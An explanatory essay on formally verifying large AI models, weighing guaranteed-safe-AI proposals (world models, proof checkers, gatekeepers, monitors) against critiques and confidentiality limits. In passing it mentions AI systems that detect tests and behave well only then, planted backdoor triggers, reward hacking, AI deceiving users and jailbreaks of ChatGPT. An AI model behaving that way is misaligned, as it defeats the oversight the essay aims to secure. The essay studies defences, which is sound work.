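# Formal verification of large AI systems: limits of scale and the problem of confidentiality

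## What has to be verified and what has to stay secret

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a written specification for every input in a stated set. Engineers have applied it for decades to processor designs, compilers and railway control software. Applying it to AI systems is newer and harder. Proving anything about a neural network takes steeply more work as the network grows, and the companies that own the largest networks keep secret much of what a checker would need to see.

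Legislators have begun to write laws that depend on verification. California's Senate Bill 53, which covers the most capable ("frontier") AI models, requires companies to disclose evidence about their models' risks and empowers government bodies to verify the companies' claims, as GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains. Those bodies need a technical way to check claims about systems they may not be allowed to inspect directly.

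### Proof and testing

Write the system as a function f that turns an input x into an output f(x). Let X be the set of inputs that matter, and let ψ be the property that the outputs ought to have. The verification problem, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, state it, is to decide whether

∀x ∈ X, ψ(f(x))

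or in words: for every x in X, the output f(x) has the property ψ. A verification tool, meaning a program that tries to settle such questions, usually works from the other end and searches for a counterexample, an x in X whose output lacks the property. Finding one refutes the claim. Showing that none exists proves it.

Testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried. The standard example is local robustness, which means that an image classifier keeps its correct label for a picture when every pixel may change by some small amount. For a grey picture of 28 by 28 pixels, even a change of at most one shade up or down per pixel allows 3^784 pictures, or about 10^374, which is far too many to test. Random tests can still estimate how often the classifier fails, which is often what an engineer wants to know, but they can't rule out a rare failure that an attacker could find by searching deliberately.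 A proof can rule it out because it covers every picture in the range.

A verification tool is sound if it never accepts a false statement, and complete if it always reaches a definite answer given enough time. Many practical tools are sound but incomplete. Any statement they verify is true, but they may return "unknown" for a true statement because their estimates were too loose to prove it.

A proof is only as useful as its specification, the exact statement of the property to be proved. Ordinary programs often have obvious specifications, such as that the program finishes or that its parts never block one another forever. It is less clear what "correct" means for a neural network, because people train networks for tasks that they cannot write down as rules. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) remarks that anyone able to formalise correctness would probably not need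 the network. Local robustness avoids this problem by requiring only that the answer stay the same for neighbouring pictures, whether or not it is right. Much of the difficulty in later arguments comes from properties that don't allow this workaround.

### Weights, training and inference

A neural network takes a list of numbers as input and transforms it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the new list on. The weights make up most of the model's parameters and determine what the model does. The architecture specifies how many layers there are, what kinds they are and how they connect.

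In training, the developer starts with random weights, runs the model on a very large number of examples and adjusts the weights after each batch to reduce the model's errors. The trained model works, often very well, but a person cannot tell from the weights how it will behave. Inference means running the trained model on an input to get an output. A language model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The surrounding software then picks a token, and the cycle repeats until the reply is complete.

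A model with 400 billion weights takes up about 800 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which fits on a single large disk. Customers of the leading companies never receive the weights. They send text to the company's servers through an API, an interface between programs, and receive text back.

### Four claims a regulator may want checked

"Verifying an AI system" can mean checking any of these claims:

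- The model has a stated property.
- This output came from this model.
- The developer trained the model as it declared.
- The software around the model is correct.

The claim that the model has a property is the one that fits the formula above, with f standing for the model itself. A weaker claim is that the model reached a certain score on a certain set of questions. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) treats evaluation as a stage with its own proofs, which a developer can use to support this weaker claim. Such a proof rules out a faked score, but it does not show how the model would answer questions outside the test.

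Verifying the origin of an output means checking a single computation, namely that the given weights, applied to the given prompt, produced the reply. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could covertly save money, including switching to a smaller model when traffic is heavy, rounding the weights more coarsely, skipping layers, cutting the model's reasoning short, and returning a stored answer to a similar earlier question. When used rarely, none of these can be detected from the text. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out that a routing service between customer and developer may also substitute another model, or an attacker may tamper with the text in transit.

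An outside evaluator faces the same difficulty from the other direction, because they can examine a model but cannot confirm that the public gets the same one. Audrey Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, sees this problem in the audits that laboratories now invite before a release. In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, Tang (2026) writes that the inspection tools may be open source, but no outsider can confirm that the system is the same or that the test transcript is complete.

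Many rules depend on claims about training. Regulators increasingly classify models as high-impact by the total computation used to train them, and Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang observe that enforcement relies on self-reporting because no technical means of verifying training exists. Other claims concern the training data. Iago Baumann, writing for the LexTech Institute in 2025, gives the examples of a person who has demanded the erasure of their records and a rights holder who wants to know whether a developer trained on protected works. At present, both have to rely on what the developer tells them.

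The software around the model also has to be verified. Ordinary code loads the weights, filters requests and keeps logs, and any proof system adds more code. In spring 2026 Google's Quantum AI group published a zero-knowledge proof (a kind of proof that keeps the underlying data hidden) about a very efficient quantum circuit for breaking a common form of encryption. Two weeks later the security firm Trail of Bits published a proof that beat Google's on every measure. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) recounts how its staff did this by exploiting memory and logic errors in Google's proving program, without any advance in quantum computing. Google repaired the program, and its scientific claims were unaffected, but until the repair a valid-looking proof did not guarantee that the claim behind it was true.

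### What each side keeps secret

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) has the most careful inventory of what a developer and an outside evaluator each want to hide and what each needs from the other. A regulator that runs its own tests is in the same position as the evaluator. The table follows this inventory and adds system prompts and hidden reasoning, both taken from Song, as well as user data.

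| Secret | Who keeps it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer | Tens of millions of dollars or more in training costs; theft; misuse of a stolen copy; national security |
| Architecture, training methods, ways of choosing outputs | Developer | Trade secrets that would let rivals get more from the same computing power |
| Training data | Developer | Cost of collecting it; private or sensitive material; data protection law; exposure to copyright claims |
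| Versions of the model without safeguards | Developer | Harm from misuse, and damage to the company's reputation |
| Safeguards, system prompts, hidden reasoning | Developer | Knowledge of a safeguard helps people to get round it; rivals could copy the design |
| User data | Developer, for its users | Privacy, contracts and data protection law |
| Test questions | Regulator | A developer that sees them can train on them, by accident or on purpose |
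| Test methods and scoring | Regulator | A developer that knows the measure can tune the model to it |
| Threat information | Regulator | Questions about cyberattacks, for instance, may help an attacker; national security |

Theft of the weights would do the most harm, since the thief would have the product and could strip out its safeguards. Secrecy about the weights extends to other information, because intermediate results inside the network can help an outsider reconstruct the model. Researchers have even worked out undisclosed dimensions of a model's architecture from the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens. A regulator who asks for seemingly harmless output may therefore be asking for a trade secret. Developers have also become more guarded over time. OpenAI described the architecture of GPT-3 in its paper on that model but withheld the details for GPT-4, citing the "competitive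 landscape".

Some reasons for secrecy deserve less sympathy than others. Bucknall and colleagues note that a developer may keep its training data opaque to defend against copyright liability, and may obscure which version of a model is which so that it can show evaluators one version and sell another. A regulator has no duty to protect either interest, but the same secrecy also protects legitimate ones.

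The regulator's secrets are easier to overlook. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* draws a comparison with Volkswagen, whose cars had software that detected official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and reduced emission controls at all other times. This was possible because the software's inputs closely tracked the published test procedure. An AI developer would find such cheating easier, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and runs the model on its own servers. The organisers of ARC-AGI, a well-known reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private set to guard against leaks of test material.

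Bucknall and colleagues formalize the conflict. Let P_M be what the model's owner wants to keep private and R_M what it requires from the evaluator, and define P_E and R_E likewise for the evaluator. If P_M and R_E overlap, the evaluator needs something that the owner wants to hide. A mutual privacy problem exists when P_E and R_M overlap as well. The owner doesn't need the evaluator's test questions themselves, but it wants assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed bounds and handling secrets safely, and watching the evaluator at work reveals the questions.

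A company can be legally obliged both to show that its AI system complies with regulation and to keep its training data confidential. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) point out in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* that the European Union's AI Act calls for evidence of compliance from many industrial systems, but handing over training data often breaches data protection law or a contract.

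### Checking without seeing

Three technical devices promise a way out, and each of them recurs throughout the debate.

A commitment is a short published fingerprint that fixes secret data without revealing it. Once a developer has published a commitment to its model's weights, it cannot later claim that different weights are the ones it committed to. A regulator can therefore approve a model by its fingerprint and later recognise it as the one it approved.

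A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement about secret data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. The prover, usually the developer, holds the secret data, and the checker, such as a regulator, needs only the proof and the public part of the statement. Combined with a commitment to the approved model's weights, the proof can establish that this model produced a given output without disclosing the weights.

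An enclave is a hardware-protected area of a processor, designed so that the machine's owner cannot read or alter its contents. Attestation is a signed statement from the hardware about which code it is running. Together they can keep data readable only inside servers shown to be trustworthy, but this requires trusting the chip's maker. Anthropic says it wants this in its own service to secure its model weights and protect its users' privacy.

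### One developer, one regulator

Suppose a developer serves a secret 400-billion-parameter model through an API. A regulator examined and approved the model last month. The regulator now wants to know that the public is using the approved model, and that it refuses every request in a defined class, such as requests for help with a certain kind of cyberattack.

The model size in the example is realistic. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype for proving which model generated a reply, after testing it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Maverick has 400.7 billion parameters, about 16 billion of which are used to compute each token, according to *Sable* (2026), a paper on a competing proof system. Anyone can download Maverick's weights, whereas the developer in the example keeps its own secret. The regulator's wish is also realistic. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema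 que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that one use Anthropic proposes for FlashProve is supporting regulators who require companies to serve only approved models.

The regulator wants to verify two different kinds of claim. The first, that the served model is the approved one, concerns where outputs come from, and the developer has to prove it for each reply against the commitment that the regulator holds. The second, that the model refuses requests in the class, concerns a property of the model: for every x in the set X of all such requests, f(x) is a refusal. If the software picks tokens partly at random, as it commonly does, this has to hold for every reply it might produce. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, and even a narrow class may contain an astronomical number of them. Somebody also has to specify exactly which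 prompts belong to X and which replies count as refusals.

The regulator needs proof both that the approved model refuses to help with the attack and that every reply came from that model. Proof of refusal doesn't protect anyone if a different model is answering. Volkswagen's test results misled people in roughly this way, because its cars controlled emissions differently on the road than in the test. If the regulator can verify only which model replied, that model might still help with the attack when someone phrases the request cleverly.

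The regulator may also have information to protect. An exact definition of the forbidden class may amount to a description of the attack, which the regulator would rather not share, but the developer cannot prove a statement it has not read.

The example raises the questions of whether anyone can produce a proof about a model of this size, and whether the regulator can check the proof without either side disclosing what it has good reason to keep secret.

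## The case for proving AI systems safe

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI think developers should have to prove their most powerful systems safe before using them, and they expect AI to do most of the proving. They also think the proof can often be about something much smaller than a 400-billion-parameter model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined the approach. Its seventeen authors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Tegmark and Omohundro had already gone further in *Provably safe systems* (2023), calling proof the only path to AI that people can control. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been trying to put the idea into practice since 2024 with a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI.

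Makers of aircraft, nuclear power stations and medical devices have to show that their products are safe. Dalrymple and colleagues want the same to apply to developers of AI systems above some level of risk, and they don't think testing can show that a system is safe. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got round its safeguards within a day. A saboteur could plant a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to find. A capable system might also recognise a test and behave well only during it, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests.

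Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI today with early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and the rate fell below 0.4 per cent per decade once engineers understood the theory. The comparison supports theory in general more than formal proof, since bridge engineers rely on calculations and safety margins.

### A world model, a specification and a proof

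Many formal proofs about neural networks concern only inputs and outputs, such as a picture and its label. Harm happens in the world, so a proof that a system will not cause harm also needs a description of what its outputs lead to. Guaranteed safe AI therefore has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verification tool then produces a proof that the system meets the specification within that model, or an upper limit on the probability that it fails. In symbols, with W for the world model, f for the AI system and C for the set of situations in which it might start, the tool has to show that

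∀c ∈ C, Pr(harm | W, f, c) ≤ p

where p is the risk that society has agreed to accept.

Britain, for example, expects millions of electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries to join its electricity grid, too many for a central control system to manage. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes SAGEflex, a project on AI that would let such devices make local decisions while working together. Grid operators have not adopted this kind of AI because it comes without safety guarantees. Suppose, for simplicity, that a single small neural network decides when the batteries in one district charge.

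The world model is then a set of equations that use the load on each power line, the charge in each battery and the network's decision to determine what can happen a minute later, with allowances for weather and demand. Nobody can predict exactly what households will do, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model list everything people might do and that the proof cover all of it. The specification might be that the probability of any line overloading during the day is at most one in a million.

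The verification tool can't simulate every possible day. It can look for a certificate, a mathematical object whose existence implies the property. One kind is a function V that assigns a non-negative number to every state of the grid, on three conditions:

- V is at most one in a million in every permitted starting state.
- V is at least 1 in every state where a line is overloaded.
- From any safe state, the average value of V one minute later is no higher than its value now, whatever the households do.

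If all three hold, the risk of an overload is at most one in a million. The same reasoning applies to a gambler who starts with £1, plays only fair games and cannot go into debt. The gambler's money does not grow on average, so the chance of ever reaching £1 million is at most one in a million.

Finding a suitable V by hand is hopeless for a complicated system. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the version of the programme's thesis that ARIA issued in May 2026, proposes training a neural network to serve as the certificate. The checker only has to test whether V meets the conditions, however it was found. But the third condition must hold for every safe state, and checking it involves the network that controls the batteries, so it helps to keep that network small or to train it so that proofs about it are easy.

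### Levels of guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each of the three parts separately, according to how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Intuitions of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | AI that generates causal models, tested against models by people | Ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets | Standard set of tests |
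| 3 | Causal models with a full audit by experts | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Random tests from a template |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they fit the laws of physics | Logical formulas with neural networks for some concepts | Automated search for failures from outside |
| 5 | None needed, because the property holds in every possible world | AI-written parts with a full human audit | Automated search that also uses the system's internal states |
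| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains uncovered at any time |
| 9 | | | Sound upper limit on the probability of failure, or a proof that it is zero |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

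A strong guarantee needs verification at level 8 or above. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the original thesis of ARIA's programme, also accepted level 7 if the training included deliberate attacks on the system. One system can mix levels, for example with a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it, but the weakest part limits the overall guarantee. A level 9 proof that relied on a level 1 world model, for instance, would only prove something about a simulator that nobody understands.

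World models will contain errors, and Dalrymple and colleagues want the guarantee to account for them. If a controller provably meets its specification for n steps within the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the controller should meet the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. When ε is one in 10,000, this lower bound is about 90 per cent over 1,000 steps but only 37 per cent over 10,000. This is one reason to approve a system for a short period and require a new proof before it continues. Critics doubt that anyone can write good enough models and specifications for open-ended systems. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so a regulator can challenge them.

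### Proofs from an AI that nobody trusts

Writing the proofs has always been the most laborious part of formal verification. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system core, needed about 27 person-years to verify 9,300 lines of code, a figure Ammann cites in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. At that rate, nobody could verify the software of a power grid, let alone a large AI system.

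The central argument for guaranteed safe AI is that an AI nobody trusts can do the work of finding proofs. A formal proof is a string of symbols in which every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length, so finding a proof can be extremely hard. A program can check a proof by reading through it and confirming that each step obeys the rules. Metamath, a system for writing formal proofs, has a checker of only 300 lines of Python, whose running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof. People who rely on the result have to trust the checker and the machine it runs on, but they don't have to understand the proof or know anything about its author.

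Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that AI may write the program and the proof but must not write the checker. Even if an AI were far more intelligent than its users and wanted to deceive them, it couldn't get a sound checker to accept a proof of a false theorem. Most other ways of using AI to supervise AI lack this protection. If one model reviews another's work and reports that it looks safe, users have to trust the reviewing model's honesty and competence.

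In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro could cite only a trend as evidence that AI would become good at writing proofs. A year earlier, researchers at Meta had built a system that proved 82.6 per cent of Metamath's theorems without human help. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to improve further by splitting large proofs into parts, as programmers split large programs. If a proof of length 2n requires a search through 2^(2n) candidates, two separate proofs of length n require only 2^n + 2^n. For n = 20 that reduces the search from about a trillion candidates to about two million. Later work has borne out their confidence in AI's ability to write proofs. Google DeepMind's agents have produced millions of lines of proof for the encryption code in the messaging app Signal, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*.

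Proof checkers may also help in training. An AI that earns rewards for passing tests can learn to pass them without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. Dalrymple argues in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that this is much harder when the reward comes from a trusted checker, because a proof has to cover every case.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that only proof is enough. A computer has finitely many states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, some sequence of events must violate it, and a sufficiently capable attacker may find that sequence. This reasoning is correct for a finite system with a precise specification. But a system may be safe even if nobody has found a proof, and the shortest proof may be too long for any computer to write down. The argument is a better reason to suspect unproved systems than to expect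 that developers can obtain the proofs they need.

Making proofs easy to check doesn't remove the need for trust. Ammann observes in the 2026 thesis that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people still have to examine. The checker must also be correct, as the faults in Google's proving program showed, although a checker of a few hundred lines is easier to inspect than a large program. Hardware matters too, since attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical behaviour of the chips.

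### Proving something smaller than the model

Even with unlimited AI labour, a proof about all 400 billion parameters of a language model might be infeasible. The difficulty of a proof depends on what is being proved safe, so the strategy is to use the large model to produce something smaller and prove that safe instead.

A proof may cover a single output instead of the whole AI system. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a language model that translates a program from C into Rust, a language that rules out many common errors. The specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and to be free of certain security flaws. The proof concerns only the two programs, so the size of the model does not matter. Dalrymple and colleagues propose the same approach for DNA synthesis, where an AI would have to show that the risk of harmful use of a sequence is below a cautious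 limit before a machine made it.

The verified system may also be an ordinary program that takes over a neural network's job. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful systems people eventually deploy will generally not be neural networks. They value networks for their ability to learn, but think that once a network has discovered a good method, a conventional program could carry it out just as efficiently and be far easier to verify. An AI could write the program directly, or researchers could extract the method from the network through mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their answers. This is the most speculative part of the case. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that an AI able to turn all its knowledge into code might already have to be as capable as a human.

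ARIA originally planned a "gatekeeper", which would let an AI system operate only within limits it provably respects. In Dalrymple's 2024 thesis, advanced AI models help build one: they search for proofs, help experts write the world model and the specification, and help train a specialised network that is easy to verify. The finished system may also include a backup controller and a monitor, which compares what happens with the world model's predictions and hands control to the backup when they diverge. A self-driving car needs such a backup because it can't simply switch off its controller on a motorway. If the monitor always acts early enough for the backup to recover, the proof can treat the main controller as a black box of any size.

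The strategy offers less to a regulator who wants a chatbot to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks. A gatekeeper could require every program the model writes to come with a proof that the program cannot access files outside a permitted folder. It could not require a similar proof for advice in plain English without a formal definition of helping with an attack. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a robust definition of harmful advice from a chatbot would need a very detailed model of the world. The strategy avoids the problem of the AI model's size most convincingly where outputs are programs, designs or commands to machines.

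### ARIA's change of course

Dalrymple hoped the programme would influence engineers and also persuade governments that powerful AI should operate only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. Using a simple game-theoretic model, he argued that rival powers would have reason to agree on this if the safe route took less than about 15 years and delivered more than 5 per cent of unconstrained AI's value along the way. ARIA planned to spend £18 million on the machine learning behind the gatekeeper and funded nine teams to prepare applications, including the grid project.

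In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part. General-purpose models were improving faster than Dalrymple had expected, and he thought they would soon acquire most of the necessary skills without special funding. ARIA then dropped the planned second round of gatekeeper applications in physical systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the original plan had assumed that dangerous AI might not become openly available, which turned out to be wrong. A gatekeeper protects the public only if people cannot bypass it, and anyone who downloads a model's weights can run the model without one. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers now looks less likely.

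The programme now focuses on computer security and on tools that let many AI agents write proofs together. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. A separate team will attack what the projects build. There is good precedent for this work. Between 2012 and 2017, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA built formally verified flight-control software, some of it for a crewed helicopter, and expert attackers could not break it. Because that software was conventional, its success supports the plan to secure code much more than the original hope of guaranteeing how powerful AI behaves. Ammann still intends to extend the methods to energy and transport as the tools mature.

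### Programs that carry their proofs

A regulator also has to be able to check a proof that someone else produced. The computer scientist George Necula proposed a way to do this in 1997, called proof-carrying code, for computers that have to run programs from strangers. It works in four steps:

1. The recipient publishes its safety rules, for example that a program may read only its own part of the memory.
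2. The supplier sends the program together with a formal proof that it obeys the rules.
3. The recipient's computer works out from the program what exactly has to be true for it to obey the rules, and checks that the proof establishes this.
4. If the check succeeds, the computer runs the program.

The recipient doesn't need to trust the supplier. If someone alters the program in transit, either the proof no longer matches it and the check fails, or the altered program still satisfies the rules.

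Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend the method from simple memory rules to the safety of advanced AI. They imagine processors that will not run any program without a proof that it meets agreed standards, and DNA synthesis machines and drones with similar restrictions. They compare this system to the approval of new medicines, except that the hardware would enforce the rules automatically.

Proof-carrying code solves part of the confidentiality problem. The supplier can keep secret its training data, its methods and the AI that wrote the program, because none of them affects whether the proof is valid. But the recipient needs the program to know what the proof is about, and for a language model the program includes the secret weights. The proof may reveal even more, because it shows step by step why the program behaves as it does.

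A gatekeeper eases the confidentiality problem because the developer could hand over a small gatekeeper with its proof and keep the large model secret. Developers normally hide their safeguards, but a proof that covers every input holds even against an attacker who has read the code. Such an attacker could still look for harms that the specification left out. The regulator would also need evidence that the developer's servers pass every reply through the gatekeeper it examined. Processors like those Tegmark and Omohundro describe could check the proof inside the developer's data centre, so the program would never have to leave the building, but the regulator would then have to trust the processors.

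Zero-knowledge proofs would go further. In principle, a developer could publish a commitment to its program and prove that it holds a valid safety proof for exactly that program, without revealing the program or the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro only briefly mention combining the two techniques, as a way to protect privacy. According to Ammann's 2026 thesis, an outsider needs good reason to believe that a proof applies to the system actually in use, and existing privacy techniques need more work before they can provide that at the necessary scale.

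## The case that proofs about large models will stay narrow

Sceptics of guaranteed safe AI argue that a proof about a powerful AI system will cover far less than the public would take "proved safe" to mean. They don't deny that formal proofs work. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* names two critiques as the most substantive: Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) and Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing tool with about a million users.

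Hatfield-Dodds says the weights of even a model with a few billion parameters are intractable to reason about. Ammann largely agrees, and Omohundro accepts the point for transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. Both reply that they want proofs about a model's outputs and actions, which a gatekeeper can check. They disagree with Hatfield-Dodds about how much such proofs can cover.

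### Writing down a refusal

The regulator wants proof that f(x) ∈ R for every x ∈ X, where X is the set of requests for help with a certain kind of cyberattack and R is the set of replies that count as refusals. A verification tool can't start until somebody has defined both sets exactly.

The simplest X is a list of forbidden prompts. A model could refuse every prompt on the list and still answer the same requests when they are reworded or translated. A list of forbidden keywords would catch a student who asks how to defend against the attack but miss an attacker who avoids those words.

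The regulator could instead define X as every prompt whose answer would help someone carry out the attack. This definition matches the regulator's intent, but whether an answer helps depends on who reads it and what they already know. A network administrator and an attacker may type the same prompt. An attacker may also split the job into a dozen ordinary programming questions, none of which belongs to X on its own. Dickson sees the same difficulty with misinformation. Nobody can know in advance whether a user will put a chatbot's reply in a private email or a political speech, and even a true statement can mislead out of context.

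A trained classifier would make the definition exact. Suppose a network g scores how dangerous a prompt is, and X contains every prompt that scores above 0.5. The tool can use this definition, although it has to reason about two networks. But the proof would only show that the model refuses the prompts g flags. If a dangerous request is phrased so that g misses it, the request is outside X, and the proof holds even if the model answers it.

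R is no easier to define, because a reply may open with an apology and then give the instructions anyway. A model that refuses everything meets the specification, so the regulator needs another specification for the requests that the model must answer.

Ammann concedes the point for chatbots, because natural language is so open that specifying safety formally seems intractable. Guaranteed safe AI suits fields that science understands well, such as power grids and supply chains. In those fields, a specification can define the states a system must never enter, without capturing everything people value. Hatfield-Dodds complained in a comment on Ammann's reply that supporters cite closed fields to argue that the method is feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI to argue that it is important. The complaint is fair in the regulator's case, since a chatbot that gives advice on cyberattacks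 is well outside the fields Ammann has in mind.

The regulator can get part of what it wants by writing rules about a model's actions instead of its text. *Containment Verification* (2026) proposes this for AI agents, which are models that can run programs, send messages and use other tools. For example, the rule that an agent may connect only to computers on an approved list is exact, and a program can enforce it. The method doesn't cover harm from the text of a reply, such as an explanation of an attack that a person then carries out.

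AI might also help write specifications. Dickson accepted in 2024 that AI would help find proofs, but expected little help with specifications and world models until superintelligence arrived, which would be too late. Ammann expects AI assistants to draft parts of both and invent cases that expose gaps, while people audit the result. The evidence so far is closer to Dickson's view. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that AI translations from ordinary language into formal language are usually well formed but often wrong in meaning. A tool can then prove the wrong statement, and users may not notice.

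### The world behind the guarantee

The engineers of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the lander's software. Dickson points out that they had no proof about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20 per cent of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50 per cent to about 40.

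Dickson thinks biology is much harder. Dalrymple and colleagues want a proven limit on the risk that someone could use a given DNA sequence to cause harm. Dickson argues that predicting exactly how a new virus affects a person would require simulating the whole body over several years. One of the most advanced simulations in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Measuring the body's starting state would be just as hard. Scientists at Google produced 1.4 petabytes of data when they mapped about a millionth of a human brain.

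Ammann replies that a world model doesn't have to be exact as long as it allows for everything that can really happen, even if it also allows for much that cannot. For example, it might put an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the exact value. For viruses, Ammann would check whether any of the virus's proteins could get it into a human cell, which means examining pairs of proteins at the cell's surface. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies. Omohundro proposes a simpler approach, in which a safety board would keep a list of permitted sequences and the proof would show only that the machine makes nothing else.

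Dickson also accuses supporters of promising a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé objects that the specification may include probabilities, such as the limit p in Dalrymple and colleagues' formula.

These replies show that nobody needs to simulate a whole body, but somebody still has to establish that the simpler model errs on the safe side. Dickson mentions that a sequence could also do harm if someone inserted it into a cell's DNA by gene editing, which a test for viral entry would not rule out. With a list of permitted sequences, a proof can show that the machine follows the board's judgement, but not that the board judged correctly. Hatfield-Dodds concludes that a world model only moves the problem elsewhere. He would rather study the threats directly, and he also asked supporters for a demonstration.

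Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, provide a small one. They trained a neural network to choose doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys, and proved that the drug's concentration in the blood never exceeds a safe limit. Let c be the concentration when a dose is due, f(c) the dose that the network chooses, and C(f(c), t) the amount that this dose adds to the concentration after time t. A verification tool checks a condition equivalent to

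c + C(f(c), t) ≤ C_safe for every c ≤ C_safe and every t

so the network never uses more than the room that is left. The doses are far enough apart for each to pass its peak before the next. The contribution of earlier doses therefore only falls, and if the total is safe before a dose, it stays safe afterwards. Repeating the argument dose by dose covers treatment of any length.

The proof holds within a model that treats the body as a single well-mixed volume, although more accurate models of vancomycin exist. The model also gives each patient a fixed rate of elimination, so the proof doesn't cover someone whose kidneys slow down during treatment. In the theorem as printed, the total includes only the network's doses and omits any drug already in the blood at the start. A proof checker cannot detect such an omission, though a pharmacologist might. A network that gave doses too small to cure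 anyone would also pass verification, and Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well theirs treats patients.

Supporters also defend their approach with a monitor that hands control to a backup when reality departs from the world model. Ammann adds that the proof then needs to look only about two steps ahead, far enough to show that the backup could still recover. Hatfield-Dodds likes monitoring but remarks that it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That is a good objection to an unconditional guarantee, but a guarantee that depends on a world model needs something to check the model.

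### From real numbers to running code

A proof may also fail to describe the program that the computer runs. Most verification tools for neural networks treat arithmetic as exact, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity give examples in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025). In single precision, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 comes to 0 because the 1 disappears in rounding, but in double precision it comes to 1. The result can also depend on the order of operations. In double precision, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 can give 0, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. Processors that split a long sum into parallel parts may add the parts in a different order each time, so the same weights and input can produce slightly different outputs.

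The property to prove is then

∀x ∈ X, ∀z ∈ r(x, E), ψ(z)

where r(x, E) is the set of all outputs that the network might produce for x in the computing environment E. Szász and colleagues proved that a tool can be sound for exact arithmetic and unsound for this statement. They also built networks that misbehaved only in particular environments, and these misled every tool they tested.

Tools for verifying ordinary software can reason about rounding. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight of them on 912 small programs with known answers. One program checks SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), which in exact arithmetic never falls as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding makes it fall from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at a slightly larger x. With 15 minutes of processor time per program, the tools on average gave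 the correct verdict on 11 per cent, the wrong verdict on 3 per cent and no verdict on the rest.

| Type of program | Number | Correct verdicts | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network layers | 86 | 42% | 4% |
| Activation functions, such as SoftSign | 57 | 25% | 16% |
| Mathematical functions, such as logarithms | 58 | 16% | 14% |
| Networks built so that outputs change slowly | 108 | 9.8% | 0% |
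| Networks that encode logic puzzles | 96 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
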